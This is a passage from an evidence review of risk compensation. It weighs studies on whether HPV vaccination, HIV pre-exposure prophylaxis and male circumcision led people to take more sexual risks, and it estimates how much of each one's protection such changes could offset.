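The Ontario study covers those later years. Smith and colleagues followed 260,493 girls from age 13 until the spring of their last school year, and counted pregnancies and STIs from grade 10 onwards, when most were between 14 and 17. About half of the girls belonged to the first two year groups offered the vaccine free at school, and the rest to the two year groups just before them. About half of the eligible girls received all three doses, compared with fewer than 1% of the older girls, for whom the doses would have cost about $400.

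The researchers used the birth-date cut-off to estimate the effect of being offered the vaccine, then adjusted for uptake to estimate the effect of receiving it.

| Outcome | Relative risk from vaccination (95% interval) | Relative risk from eligibility | Extra cases per 1,000 vaccinated girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.99 (0.79 to 1.23) | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09) | 0.70 (−7.57 to 8.97) |
| STIs other than HPV | 0.81 (0.62 to 1.05) | 0.92 (0.83 to 1.03) | −4.92 (−11.49 to 1.65) |
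| Either | 0.96 (0.81 to 1.14) | 0.99 (0.93 to 1.06) | −0.61 (−10.71 to 9.49) |

The two pregnancy estimates are both very close to no effect, but they fall on opposite sides of it because the absolute and relative figures come from separate statistical models.

The apparent fall in STIs is less informative about behaviour, because the vaccine prevents most genital warts and doctors had probably recorded some cases of them under "other venereal diseases". The researchers therefore consider pregnancy the better indicator.

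About 39 in every 1,000 girls became pregnant during the study. The confidence interval for the effect of vaccination includes an increase of up to 9 pregnancies per 1,000 girls, a relative rise of 23%, so the study does not rule out some change in behaviour. The estimates for the effect of eligibility are more precise because they need no adjustment for incomplete uptake. Their upper limit for the relative rise in pregnancies from offering the vaccine is about 9%, which is the more useful figure for a government deciding whether to run a programme.

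The design also guards against mistaking an existing trend for an effect of the vaccine. The share of girls who became pregnant fell from 4.3% among those born in 1992 to 3.4% among those born in 1995, but the fall had begun before any of them were eligible for vaccination. Simply comparing the year groups would have made the vaccine appear to reduce pregnancies.

### Partners, condoms and first sex

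Researchers have to rely on surveys to learn how many partners a girl had and whether they used condoms, because medical records do not show this. In British Columbia, Ogilvie and colleagues (2018) compared school surveys from 2003, 2008 and 2013, which span the start of the province's vaccination programme. By the last survey, fewer girls reported having had sex, and more of those who had were using condoms. This counts against any large move towards riskier behaviour. But if teenagers were becoming more cautious anyway, as they seem to have been in Ontario, judging by its pregnancy figures, that trend could hide a small increase in risky behaviour caused by vaccination.

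Nearly all of this research concerns girls. Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues (2019), in *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut*, suggest this reflects a sexual double standard, since people have worried much less about how the vaccine might affect boys' behaviour. They surveyed 241 people aged 18 to 22 in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan, including 73 men.

After adjusting for age, sex, race, alcohol and drug use, vaccinated participants had 0.80 times the odds of ever having had sex compared with unvaccinated participants (interval 0.41 to 1.58). They reported 0.81 times as many partners for each year since they first had sex (0.65 to 1.00). People vaccinated before they first had sex tended to start having sex somewhat earlier (hazard ratio 1.27), but the interval of 0.86 to 1.87 is consistent with no difference.

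How the researchers classified people could have hidden an effect of vaccination on the age of first sex. They counted participants as vaccinated only if they got their first dose no later than the year they first had sex. Someone who first had sex at 14 had less time to get vaccinated than someone who first had sex at 18, so early starters were more likely to be counted as unvaccinated, which would make vaccination appear to delay sex.

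Among people who had had vaginal sex, the vaccinated were also less likely to say they always used protection (41%, against 62% of the unvaccinated). Only 26 unvaccinated people answered the question, and the researchers did not find the difference significant. This sample is too small to justify the certainty of the paper's title, and far too small to show whether men and women respond differently.

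### The studies that point the other way

The Dutch survey is the most substantial evidence against the general finding. Researchers sent questionnaires to girls who had been eligible for a catch-up vaccination campaign in 2009, first when they were 16 or 17 and then about every six months for two years. At the start, 56% of vaccinated girls and 52% of unvaccinated girls had had sex. By the end, the figures were 80% and 71%, and the odds ratio between the groups had grown from 1.19 to 1.49.

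The share who used a condom every time with a steady partner fell from 17% to 9% among vaccinated girls and from 19% to 14% among the unvaccinated. The researchers found no difference in condom use with casual partners, where the risk of infection is usually greater. Sexually active vaccinated girls had about 0.25 fewer partners on average, perhaps partly because more of them had only recently started having sex.

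Multiple testing could explain some of this, but not all of it. The researchers compared the groups on eight measures of sexual behaviour and tested whether each gap changed over time. Only the gaps in ever having had sex and in overall condom use did, and both changes were barely significant. If the vaccine had no effect and the eight tests were independent, two or more would reach significance by chance about 6% of the time. Because the measures are related, false positives would occur together more often, so the growth in the gaps may be due to chance. The final gap in sexual experience is harder to attribute to chance, because its interval runs from 1.18 to 1.87.

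Self-selection explains that gap better. Only about half of eligible girls had been vaccinated, and they were more likely than the others to drink alcohol, use contraception and live in towns and cities. The first questionnaire came more than a year after the campaign, so nobody knows how the groups differed beforehand. Only 15% of the girls invited took part, and nearly half of those dropped out before the study ended.

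When the researchers adjusted for urban living, education and contraceptive use, the odds ratio for ever having had sex fell to 1.03, which they interpreted as no real difference. But girls often start using contraception because they are having sex or expect to soon. Adjusting for it means comparing girls at a similar stage in their sex lives, which could remove a real effect of the vaccine. Self-selection remains the most likely cause, though the Dutch survey cannot prove it.

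Results from elsewhere support this reading, because vaccinated people do not always take more risks than unvaccinated people. Kumakech, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Cervical cancer risk perceptions, sexual risk behaviors and sexually transmitted infections*, cite research from Colombia in which vaccinated women were more likely to use condoms consistently. If the vaccine itself made behaviour riskier, its effect should vary less between countries. But the people who seek vaccination could easily be more inclined to take risks in one country and more cautious in another.

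Two other surveys show how strong self-selection can be among adults. *Health Outcome Determinants of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination in Adult Women in Spain* put expected vaccination at 62.4% among women using contraception and 33.5% among other women. In *A Cross‐Sectional Look at HPV Vaccine Acceptance and Associated Factors*, a survey of male students in Lebanon, 19.2% of men who usually had two or more partners had received the vaccine, compared with 3.2% of men with one. Adults with more partners have good reason to seek the vaccine. Only 17 of the students had received it, and the survey did not compare their behaviour before and after vaccination, so it gives no reason to revise the Cochrane conclusion.

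### Why vaccinated women in Uganda seemed to start earlier

The other contrary result comes from Kumakech and colleagues, whose "5 year follow up study" was actually a single survey in 2014. They questioned 438 sexually active young women in Ibanda, a district where a pilot programme had vaccinated schoolgirls in 2008. The vaccinated women had first had sex at an average age of 15.5 and the unvaccinated at 16.1, a statistically significant difference.

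Self-selection is unlikely to explain this result. Vaccination had reached about 95% of eligible girls, leaving too few unvaccinated girls in the same school year for a comparison, so the researchers drew the unvaccinated group from older school years. When surveyed, the vaccinated women averaged 18.1 years old and the unvaccinated women 19.1.

That single year can produce the whole difference, because the survey included only women who had already had sex. If equal numbers of women start at each age from 14 to 19, a survey of 18-year-olds includes those who started between 14 and 18, at an average age of 16. A survey of 19-year-olds also includes those who started at 19, which raises the average to 16.5. The younger group appears to have started half a year earlier, although the two groups behave identically.

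The adjusted results fit this explanation. After the researchers allowed for age, education and other characteristics, vaccinated women had 0.95 times the odds of unvaccinated women of having first had sex before 16, though the confidence interval is still wide (0.54 to 1.68). Blood tests found too few infections to help much. One vaccinated and three unvaccinated women had syphilis, and two vaccinated and five unvaccinated women had HIV.

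### What did vaccinated girls believe about their protection?

In the Netherlands, most vaccinated girls understood the limits of the HPV vaccine, although critics had feared that girls would think it protected them against all sexual risk. At the first questionnaire, 89% of vaccinated girls knew that it did not protect against all STIs, and 97% knew that condoms were still necessary. Both figures were slightly higher than among unvaccinated girls.

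Vaccinated Dutch girls were less likely than unvaccinated girls to know that the vaccine did not cover every type of HPV (58% against 70%), although the gap had almost closed two years later. The researchers worried that those who did not know this might later skip cervical screening because they thought they were no longer at risk, which would be risk compensation even if their sexual behaviour did not change.

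Misunderstanding was much more common in Uganda. *Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination and Adolescent Girls' Knowledge and Sexuality* (Turiho, Muhwezi and colleagues, 2015) found that only 32% of vaccinated girls in Ibanda correctly answered that the vaccine does not protect against other sexually transmitted diseases, even after weeks of health education through leaflets, radio programmes and a travelling film show.

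*No difference in sexual behavior of adolescent girls* (Aujo, Bakeera-Kitaka and colleagues, 2014) compared 200 girls in a district with vaccination and 200 in a neighbouring district without it. More girls in the vaccinated district wrongly thought the vaccine prevented other sexually transmitted diseases (42.5% against 31.5%), but more also knew that it did not (52.5% against 41%), because the campaign had led more of them to form an opinion.

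Turiho and colleagues found no sign that vaccinated girls felt safer. About 20% of them thought they had a high chance of catching HIV or another STI, compared with 13% of unvaccinated girls, and the difference shrank after adjustment for age and knowledge. The two groups were almost equally likely to support delaying first sex (56% and 54%). Girls who knew more about HPV tended to rate their own risk as higher, so the lessons that came with the vaccine may have counteracted any false sense of security. If so, a programme that vaccinated girls without teaching them about HPV might have different results.

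Turiho and colleagues analysed only girls with no sexual experience, so they left out any whom vaccination had already encouraged to start having sex. But they excluded similar shares of girls in the two districts, about 13% of the vaccinated and 14% of the unvaccinated.

Aujo and colleagues asked girls directly about their behaviour, but only three in the vaccinated district and five in the other said they had had sex. The researchers had planned the study assuming that more than a fifth would be sexually active. With only eight who were, the study could not have detected even a large effect. One 12-year-old predicted that some girls would feel free to have sex once immunised, but she was talking about other girls.

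A better test is whether girls who feel safer after vaccination go on to take more risks. Kumakech and colleagues cite an American study by Mayhew and colleagues that followed vaccinated girls and young women aged 13 to 21. It found no significant link between how they perceived their risk after vaccination and their later sexual behaviour.

Some adult men, however, expected to use condoms less if they were vaccinated against HPV. *The Potential Risk Compensation after Receiving HPV Vaccination* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 948 unvaccinated men who have sex with men in southwest China, of whom 14.1% expected this. The paper cites an earlier survey in which 34.6% of men who have sex with men expected to use condoms less after an HIV vaccine. The surveys are not directly comparable, but the difference would make sense if fear of HIV is a stronger reason to use condoms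 than fear of HPV. Stated intentions are weak evidence of later behaviour, and most of the girls in school programmes did not already have a habit of using condoms.

### How much protection could riskier behaviour have cancelled?

Cancer records can test the prediction that riskier behaviour would completely offset the vaccine's benefit, without asking anyone about sex. Henschke and colleagues found that people vaccinated at 16 or younger had an 80% lower risk of cervical cancer, with an interval from 56% to 91%. This comparison with unvaccinated people already includes any cancers that resulted from vaccinated people taking more risks, so most of the benefit remained even if some did.

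The Dutch survey gives a rough worst case if we assume that vaccination caused the entire gap in sexual experience at the end of the study, when 80% of vaccinated girls and 71% of the others had had sex. Vaccination would then have raised the number of girls exposed by 13%. If cancer risk rose in proportion, the offset at 80% protection would be 0.13 × 0.20 / 0.80, or about 3%. Exposure would have to rise by 400% to cancel the vaccine's benefit. Many of the girls who had not yet had sex would have started within a few years, so the lasting increase would be smaller than 13%.

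The vaccine would not reduce the effect of that increase on chlamydia or pregnancy. A 13% rise in those would be a real harm, and the results of the large studies don't quite rule it out. In Ontario, the best estimate is a 4% fall in pregnancies and STIs combined among vaccinated girls, but the confidence interval extends to a 14% rise.

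## Did people taking PrEP take more sexual risks?

PrEP is the most contested of the four cases, partly because the two sides often answer different questions, about condom use, other infections or protection against HIV. Many gay and bisexual men used condoms less while on PrEP, although studies of female sex workers in Senegal and Benin found no such fall. Recorded infections that PrEP doesn't prevent usually rose, but extra testing and the timing of enrolment explain part of the rise, and researchers disagree about the rest. The evidence is much clearer that riskier behaviour didn't cancel the protection against HIV, since people who kept taking the pills hardly ever caught it, even where condom use had fallen steeply.

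### The early trials

iPrEx, whose 2010 results showed that PrEP could protect men who have sex with men, gave 2,499 men and transgender women in six countries either the drug or a placebo. Comparing those two groups could not reveal risk compensation, so Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, compared participants by what they believed they were taking. They looked first at people who had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom before the trial. Those who thought they had the drug were 0.9 times as likely to report it later as those who thought they had the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.4.

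If feeling protected had made people careless, those who believed they were taking the drug should have become more careful after treatment ended. Eight weeks later, the share of participants reporting condomless receptive sex had fallen from 26.4% to 22.5%, but people who had believed they were on the drug were no more likely than the others to have stopped having it. New syphilis infections also fell in both arms, from about 6 per 100 person-years in the first year to 3.9 in the third.

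Marcus and colleagues also found that people who thought they had the drug had reported more receptive partners before they took any pills (12.8 on average, against 7.7). A researcher who saw only the later figures might have attributed that difference to PrEP.

These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. Risk compensation requires people to believe that they have the drug and that it works. Twelve weeks into iPrEx, only 177 participants thought they had the drug and rated it highly effective. The interval for this group runs from 0.3 to 2.1, so their risk-taking could have doubled without the trial detecting it. Reviews that pooled the early trials have the same weakness. Giguère and colleagues cite a review of 18 PrEP studies that found no link with riskier behaviour, but in most of those studies participants knew they might be taking a placebo.

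The 544 men in PROUD knew whether they were getting PrEP immediately or later. All of them had recently had anal sex without a condom and expected to do so again. *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) compared the two groups' answers after a year. Among men who had started immediately, 21% reported condomless receptive sex with ten or more partners in the previous 90 days, against 12% of men in the deferred group. The total number of anal sex partners did not differ significantly, so the gap probably reflects less condom use rather than more sex.

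Because the researchers randomly chose which men got PrEP first, this is some of the best evidence that PrEP changed behaviour, at least for a minority of men. But it is a single result from questionnaires that only 406 of the 544 men returned. The researchers had also planned to track behaviour with monthly forms, but too few men completed them.

### Condom use among gay and bisexual men

*Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies of men and transgender women who knew they were taking PrEP. Thirteen measured sexual behaviour, and none found a significant rise in the share of men having any condomless sex.

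The share of men who had any condomless sex had little room to rise, because men often qualified for PrEP on the basis that they already had condomless sex. The share also would not change if a man went from having condomless sex with one partner to having it with ten. The increases appeared in more detailed measures, such as the share of men who never used condoms or who had condomless sex with a partner who had HIV or did not know his status. In two studies, between 25% and 41% of participants said they were using condoms less. Four studies counted all anal sex partners, with or without condoms, and none found a significant increase due to PrEP.

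The steepest fall in condom use was among patients at a clinic in Madrid. Ayerdi Aguirrebengoa, Vera García and colleagues (*Low use of condom and high STI incidence*, 2021) followed 110 PrEP users there, 108 of them men, for two years from 2017.

| Condom use in anal sex | Before PrEP | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | 85% | 30% |
| Less than half the time | 10% | 50% |
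| Never | 5% | 20% |

Partner numbers changed much less. The share with more than ten partners a month rose from 20% to 28%, but the overall change was not significant. The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much condom use would have fallen without PrEP. It also included only people who stayed for the full two years. But such a large, rapid fall in condom use is hard to attribute entirely to a general trend.

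A longer study in Amsterdam seems to contradict this. Van den Elshout, Wijstma and colleagues (2024) report in *Sexual behaviour and incidence of sexually transmitted infections* on 367 people, nearly all men, followed for a median of 3.9 years. After adjustment for age, the number of sex partners fell by 14% with each year on PrEP, and condomless acts with casual partners fell by 8%. The researchers suggest that regular conversations with nurses and doctors may have led men to make more considered decisions, but acknowledge that men may have enrolled when their need for PrEP was unusually high.

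However, these trends begin after the men had started PrEP, because the analysis leaves out the enrolment visit. At enrolment, participants reported a median of 6 condomless acts with casual partners in the previous three months. Over the study as a whole, the median was 10. Total anal sex acts fell from 22 at enrolment to 18. Most likely, the men had slightly less sex on PrEP but used condoms for less of it, and condomless sex then declined slowly from its new level. An 8% annual fall would lower it by only about 22% over three years, so it may not have returned to its level at enrolment.

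Dropout is unlikely to have caused the decline. In Amsterdam, men who had fewer condomless acts tended to stop PrEP sooner, which should have raised the average among those who remained.

Mesner and colleagues linked PrEP to 2.5 extra condomless partners in Los Angeles, which is consistent with the fall in Madrid. Their estimate adjusts for how many condomless partners each man had already reported, which deals with the most obvious form of self-selection. But men may still have started PrEP because they expected to have more partners soon.

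### Why some men changed and others did not

Gafos and colleagues interviewed 41 PROUD participants, 33 of whom had used PrEP. About half of the users relaxed other precautions after starting it. The researchers chose interviewees to include men with different levels of risk, so this proportion does not estimate how common risk compensation is. The interviews are more useful for showing which precautions users had been taking before PrEP.

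Most of the men had rules for avoiding HIV before they took PrEP. Some used condoms only with certain partners. Others had sex without condoms only in the insertive role, which carries less risk, or only with men whose HIV treatment had made the virus undetectable. They often broke these rules, especially after drinking or taking drugs. One man had stopped using condoms a year and a half earlier, without PrEP, because he wanted "not to be afraid anymore". PrEP added protection for men like him, whose behaviour had already changed, but it gave men who had kept to their rules a reason to loosen them.

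People who doubt that a pill works have little reason to change their behaviour because of it, so risk compensation may have increased as confidence in PrEP grew. Consistent with this, Traeger and colleagues found a stronger link between PrEP and STIs in studies that finished collecting data in 2016 or later. The only study in their review that reported a significant fall in condomless receptive sex was also the earliest, an open-label continuation of iPrEx.

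But condom use was also changing among men who never took PrEP. Jenness, Sharma and colleagues note that condomless sex among American men who have sex with men had been increasing since the early 2000s, well before PrEP became available (*Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation*, 2017). Later studies that compared men with their own past would have picked up some of this trend. Growing confidence probably made a difference, but we cannot tell how much by comparing early studies with late ones.

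### Sex workers in Senegal and Benin

In the randomised referral trial in Dakar, Toh and colleagues found no sign that female sex workers gave up condoms when they took PrEP, even though clients pay more for sex without one. They estimated that taking PrEP raised the share of women who had used a condom with each of their last three clients by 25.8 percentage points, with an interval from 5.2 to 46.4. For the last client alone, the estimated rise was 7.9 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 10.4 points to a rise of 26.3.

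The apparent increase in condom use deserves some scepticism. Of the 500 women in the trial, 95 refused the final survey or could not be found and 97 had left sex work, which left 308 for the analysis. The survey took place only three to eight months after the first group's referral. The estimates also rely on what the women told interviewers. When the researchers asked indirectly, the estimates were smaller and no longer statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the trial found no fall in condom use than that PrEP increased it.

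The women's beliefs help explain why they kept using condoms. Toh and colleagues asked 97 PrEP users how likely they would be to catch HIV from a partner who had it.

| Protection used | "Very unlikely" to catch HIV |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6% |
| PrEP only | 38% |
| Condom only | 40% |
| Both | 91% |

Most of these women thought PrEP gave helpful but incomplete protection, and saw a large benefit in combining it with condoms. One in five thought infection likely or very likely if they relied on PrEP alone. If women came to trust the pills more, condoms would seem to add less protection, and the researchers warn that condom use could then fall.

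In Benin, Giguère and colleagues tested vaginal swabs for male DNA, a sign of unprotected sex, and found no significant trend over two years in the share that contained it. Swabs are better evidence than interviews, but only 30 of the 255 women were followed to the last visit, and there was no comparison group. The results make a large early rise in unprotected sex unlikely, but they are weak evidence about the second year.

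Giguère and colleagues set out four conditions for risk compensation. People must notice the protection, feel safer because of it, want to take more risk and be able to do so. They suspect that the women in Benin did not feel safer or want to take more risk. At different visits, between 43% and 78% of the women had taken all their pills in the previous week, so many had little cause to feel safe. Condoms also still protected them against other infections and pregnancy, and 85% of the women used no hormonal contraception when they enrolled.

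### Did other infections rise?

If men on PrEP use condoms less, they should catch more chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis unless something else offsets the change. Five sources give a relative figure for these infections on PrEP. *A Prospective Incidence Study on Sexually Transmitted Infections and HIV* (Jansen, Crowell and colleagues, 2026) gives the German figure, from the BRAHMS study, which offered 1,017 men in seven cities a test every three months for up to a year.

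| Source | What it compared | Relative figure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCormack and colleagues | Immediate and deferred PrEP, assigned at random | 1.07 (odds) | 0.78 to 1.46* |
| Traeger and colleagues | Eight pooled studies, mostly before and after starting | 1.24 (odds) | 0.99 to 1.54 |
| von Schreeb and colleagues | Danish men before and after starting | 1.35 (rate) | 1.18 to 1.56 |
| Jansen and colleagues | German men's visits with and without PrEP use | 1.29 (odds) | 1.05 to 1.58 |
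| Mesner and colleagues | Los Angeles men's periods on and off PrEP | 0.75 (hazard) | 0.45 to 1.27 |

*90% interval; the others are 95%.

Two of the sources found a significant increase and three did not, but a true rise of 20% to 25% would fit inside all five intervals. The "no difference" and "increase" results are therefore closer than the papers' titles suggest. The overlap does not prove that such a rise occurred, because the figures measure slightly different things and each study has its own biases.

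PROUD has the strongest design but does not settle whether PrEP increased sexual risk-taking. In the immediate group, 57% of men were diagnosed with at least one bacterial STI, compared with 50% in the deferred group. Men collecting pills visited the clinic more often and averaged 4.2 STI screens, compared with 3.6 for the others. Adjusting for this difference in screening lowered the odds ratio from 1.33 to 1.07. For rectal gonorrhoea or chlamydia, a sign of receptive sex without a condom, the adjusted ratio was 1.00, although its confidence interval included a 38% rise in the odds. The adjustment could also have removed part of a real effect if some men had extra screens because they had taken more risks or had symptoms.

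Men rarely use condoms for oral sex, so a fall in condom use should raise rectal infections much more than throat infections. The pooled studies fit this pattern reasonably well. Traeger and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.59 for rectal chlamydia (interval 1.19 to 2.13), against 1.23 for chlamydia anywhere in the body. In Germany, men on PrEP also had more rectal infections than men not taking it, but not more throat or urethral infections.

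The Danish results do not fit the idea that less condom use caused most of the rise in infections. After adjusting for age and testing, von Schreeb and colleagues found that rectal chlamydia was 1.26 times as common on PrEP as before it, and throat chlamydia 1.19 times. For gonorrhoea, the figures were 1.12 in the rectum and 1.16 in the throat. If less condom use were the main cause, rectal infections should have risen clearly more than throat infections. Having more partners, or effects of testing that the adjustment did not fully remove, would affect both sites.

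Von Schreeb and colleagues give more weight to timing. Infections were already climbing before men started PrEP, so the researchers think men sought the pills during a risky period of their lives. This is a good argument against attributing the whole rise to PrEP, but PrEP could still have contributed, because the risky period might have ended sooner if the men had still been afraid of HIV. Testing this would require a comparison with similar men who went through the same kind of period without PrEP.

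Jansen and colleagues adjusted the German figure for the number of casual partners with whom each man had condomless sex. If PrEP leads men to have more such partners, this adjustment removes part of the effect that critics worry about. The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.57, but it also reflects any differences that already existed between PrEP users and non-users. The study also counted *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that doctors often left untreated, so some men probably tested positive for the same infection more than once.

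Men in the Los Angeles study reported more condomless partners but did not catch more gonorrhoea or chlamydia. This may be because each additional condomless partner in the study was associated with only a 1% higher hazard of infection, while a previous infection doubled it. At that rate, 2.5 more partners would raise the hazard by 2% or 3%, far too little for a study of 397 men to detect. Mesner and colleagues suggest that a man's sexual network may matter more than his number of partners. If so, counts of condomless partners are a poor guide to how much extra risk men face.

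Very high infection rates among PrEP users do not show whether PrEP led people to take more sexual risks, either. The Madrid clinic found 197 STIs per 100 person-years, and the Amsterdam clinic found an STI at 87 visits per 100 person-years. Both programmes selected people at high risk and tested them often, and neither reported a comparable rate from before PrEP. Infections did not keep rising at either clinic. In Amsterdam the rate was about 22% lower in the second and third years than in the first, and in Madrid it was much the same after two years as after six months.

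### How regular testing can hold infections down

Frequent testing makes infections easier to find, but it can also prevent some, because people who get treatment sooner have less time to infect others. The number of people to whom one case passes an infection is roughly:

onward infections = exposures per month × chance of transmission per exposure × months infectious

Suppose, as before, that silent infections clear up by themselves after six months. With one test a year, the half that doctors miss last the full six months and the half they find last three months on average, so the average infectious period is 4.5 months. With a test every three months, it falls by two-thirds, to 1.5 months.

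If testing shortens the infectious period by a share d and exposure rises by a share k, silent infections spread at (1 − d)(1 + k) times their former rate. The formula for remaining HIV risk has the same form, with the drug in place of testing. If d is two-thirds, condomless sex could triple before silent infections spread as fast as before.

Real programmes will achieve less than this, because the calculation assumes perfect tests, immediate treatment and partners who follow the same schedule. Many partners are not on PrEP and get tested less often. A man who is cured quickly can also be reinfected sooner, so he may have more infections in a year even though he passes fewer on.

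The benefit of more frequent testing also depends on how often people were tested before. Men in Denmark went from about 1.6 to 3.6 chlamydia tests a year, so the effect there could have been substantial. In PROUD, men still waiting for PrEP already averaged 3.6 screens during the study, so faster treatment can explain little of the similarity between the two groups.

BRAHMS offers the most direct evidence that regular testing reduces infections, because it tested all participants in the same way. Between months 3 and 12, new chlamydia infections fell by 24% and new gonorrhoea infections by 26%. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to testing and treatment, possibly helped by counselling. Their explanation is plausible because more than 80% of the infections would have gone unnoticed without routine screening.

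However, the whole decline appeared at the final visit. At nine months, both infections were at least as common as at three months. Only about one in seven of the final visits took place after Germany's first COVID-19 lockdown. Among men with casual partners, the share who had condomless sex with them also fell slightly, from 81% to 77%. The study had no comparison group that was tested less often, so it cannot separate the effect of testing from these other influences.

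Jansen and colleagues also cite a review in which screening every two or three months cut the share of positive results by 75%, compared with 50% for screening every four to six months. This is weaker evidence for frequent testing than it seems, because a test that covers a shorter period will find fewer infections even if people catch just as many.

Frequent testing also has harms. It finds many infections that cause no symptoms, and treating them means using more antibiotics, which may encourage drug resistance and disturb the body's normal bacteria. Some countries have begun to offer doxycycline, an antibiotic taken after sex to prevent bacterial STIs. This could reduce the spillover harm from condomless sex, but it raises the same concern about resistance, and nobody yet knows how much extra benefit frequent screening gives people who take it.

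### Did riskier behaviour cancel the protection against HIV?

The 86% reduction in HIV infections in PROUD (90% confidence interval 64% to 96%) comes from three cases in the immediate group and 20 in the deferred group. The deferred group had some other protection, since doctors prescribed them 174 emergency courses of HIV drugs after possible exposure. McCormack and colleagues calculate that giving PrEP to 13 similar men for a year would prevent one infection.

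The 86% already includes any harm from riskier behaviour, because the men knew they had PrEP and could act accordingly. The result was still better than in any placebo-controlled trial, probably because people take a pill more reliably when they know it is real, and this benefit evidently outweighed any extra risk.

The infections that did occur mostly involved people who were not taking PrEP at the time.

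| Study | HIV infections | What researchers know about PrEP use |
|---|---|---|
| PROUD, immediate group | 3 | One man was probably infected before he started; the other two had apparently run out of pills |
| Amsterdam | 2 in 1,258 person-years | One had stopped months earlier; the other was taking the pills properly |
| Madrid | 0 among 110 people in two years | 98% reported taking the pills reliably |
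| Germany | 5 among 1,017 men | Four were not using PrEP |
| Los Angeles | 17 among 397 men | None reported current use at or just before infection |

These counts are not from a controlled comparison, and people may misreport whether they take their pills. But if condomless sex had cancelled the protection, HIV infections should have been common among people taking PrEP. The Amsterdam group had one confirmed case in four years, along with a very high rate of other STIs.

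The Madrid figures allow a rough estimate of the offset when condom use falls sharply. Suppose that people who used condoms more than half the time used them for 75% of acts, that those who used them less than half the time used them for 25%, and that condoms protect perfectly. Condomless sex would then have risen from about 33% of acts to 65%, increasing exposure by about 95%. If PrEP is 99% effective, the offset is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 1%. The offset is about 15% if PrEP is 86% effective, and about 53% at the cautious value of 64%.

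The same change in behaviour can therefore offset almost none of PrEP's benefit or more than half of it, depending on how reliably people take the pills. Most of the Madrid participants took their pills reliably, so the offset for them was probably close to the lowest of these figures. The danger is greater for people who stop using condoms when they start PrEP and do not resume when they come off it. In Amsterdam, 27% of participants stopped taking PrEP at least once, and younger men and those with signs of depression or anxiety tended to stop sooner. Seven of the 17 men who caught HIV in Los Angeles had used PrEP at some point.

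### What happens when a whole population changes?

Individual studies cannot show how less condom use affects people who are not on PrEP. Jenness and colleagues explored this with a computer model of HIV spreading through sexual partnerships among American men over ten years. In the model, 40% of eligible men are prescribed PrEP. Of these, 62% take at least four pills a week, which lowers their risk of infection per sex act by 95%, and 21% take none. The researchers then simulated different groups of these men giving up condoms completely.

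| Which PrEP users give up condoms | HIV infections prevented | Years of PrEP use per infection prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 24 |
| Those who take at least four pills a week | 34.6% | 27 |
| Also those who take two or three | 33.9% | 28 |
| Also those who take fewer than two | 32.0% | 29 |
| Also those who take none | 25.4% | 38 |

When only men who take some pills stop using condoms, the population loses at most about 4% of PrEP's benefit. When men who take no pills also stop using condoms, the loss rises to about 24%, the worst case in the model.

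The slight improvement in the second and third rows comes from the rules for who can get PrEP. When a man on PrEP stops using condoms, some of his partners become eligible for PrEP because they are now having condomless sex with him. In the version where men who take at least two pills a week give up condoms, the risk per exposure rises by 8% for men on PrEP and by about 1% for men who are not. But more men are now on PrEP, and their risk is still lower than other men's, so the average risk across all men falls slightly.

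This benefit depends on PrEP reaching the newly eligible men. If a health service had a fixed number of PrEP places, their risk would rise without any added protection. The model's results support the view that PrEP users' own behaviour is unlikely to undo the effect on HIV, but the model leaves out two of the critics' main concerns. It counts only HIV, not syphilis or gonorrhoea, and it doesn't test a wider decline in condom use because it assumes that men outside PrEP partnerships keep using condoms as before.

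Long-acting injections could change this balance in both directions. Lenacapavir is injected at a clinic every six months, so there are no daily pills to forget, and fewer people would give up condoms while having little protection against HIV. But people who visit a clinic twice a year may have fewer STI tests than people who come every three months for pills. If people kept using condoms less but no longer had tests every three months, risk compensation could cancel less of PrEP's benefit against HIV while causing more harm through other STIs.

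## Did circumcised men take more sexual risks?

Circumcised men seem to have taken few, if any, more sexual risks than other men. In two of the three randomised trials, they reported more sex or less condom use on a few measures, but the differences were far too small to cancel their protection against HIV. Studies of men circumcised in ordinary health programmes mostly found no increase in risk-taking, though their designs are weaker. Much less is known about women, some of whom overestimate how much a partner's circumcision protects them.

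Circumcision is a harder test than PrEP of whether people keep the protection they gain. It lowers a man's risk of HIV by only about 60%, so a 150% rise in exposure would cancel the benefit, and a rise that large is possible. The protection is also permanent, which means poor adherence can't be mistaken for riskier behaviour. Because there is no placebo for circumcision, every man in the trials knew whether he'd had the operation.

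### What men reported in the three trials

Between 2002 and 2006, researchers in three trials randomly assigned about 11,000 men in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda to be circumcised immediately or about two years later. *Randomized, Controlled Intervention Trial of Male Circumcision for Reduction of HIV Infection* (Auvert, Taljaard and colleagues, 2005) covers the South African trial, in Orange Farm near Johannesburg. *Male circumcision for HIV prevention in young men in Kisumu, Kenya* (Bailey, Moses and colleagues, 2007) and *Male circumcision for HIV prevention in men in Rakai, Uganda* (Gray, Kigozi and colleagues, 2007) cover the other two.

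| Trial | Men | HIV infections (circumcised, control) | Reduction in HIV (95% interval) | Significant differences in circumcised men's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Farm | 3,274, aged 18–24 | 20, 49 | 60% (32 to 76) | More sexual contacts |
| Kisumu | 2,784, aged 18–24 | 22, 47 | 53% (22 to 72) | More condomless sex and less consistent condom use at two years |
| Rakai | 4,996, aged 15–49 | 22, 45 | 51% (16 to 72) | More condom use at six months; less alcohol with sex |

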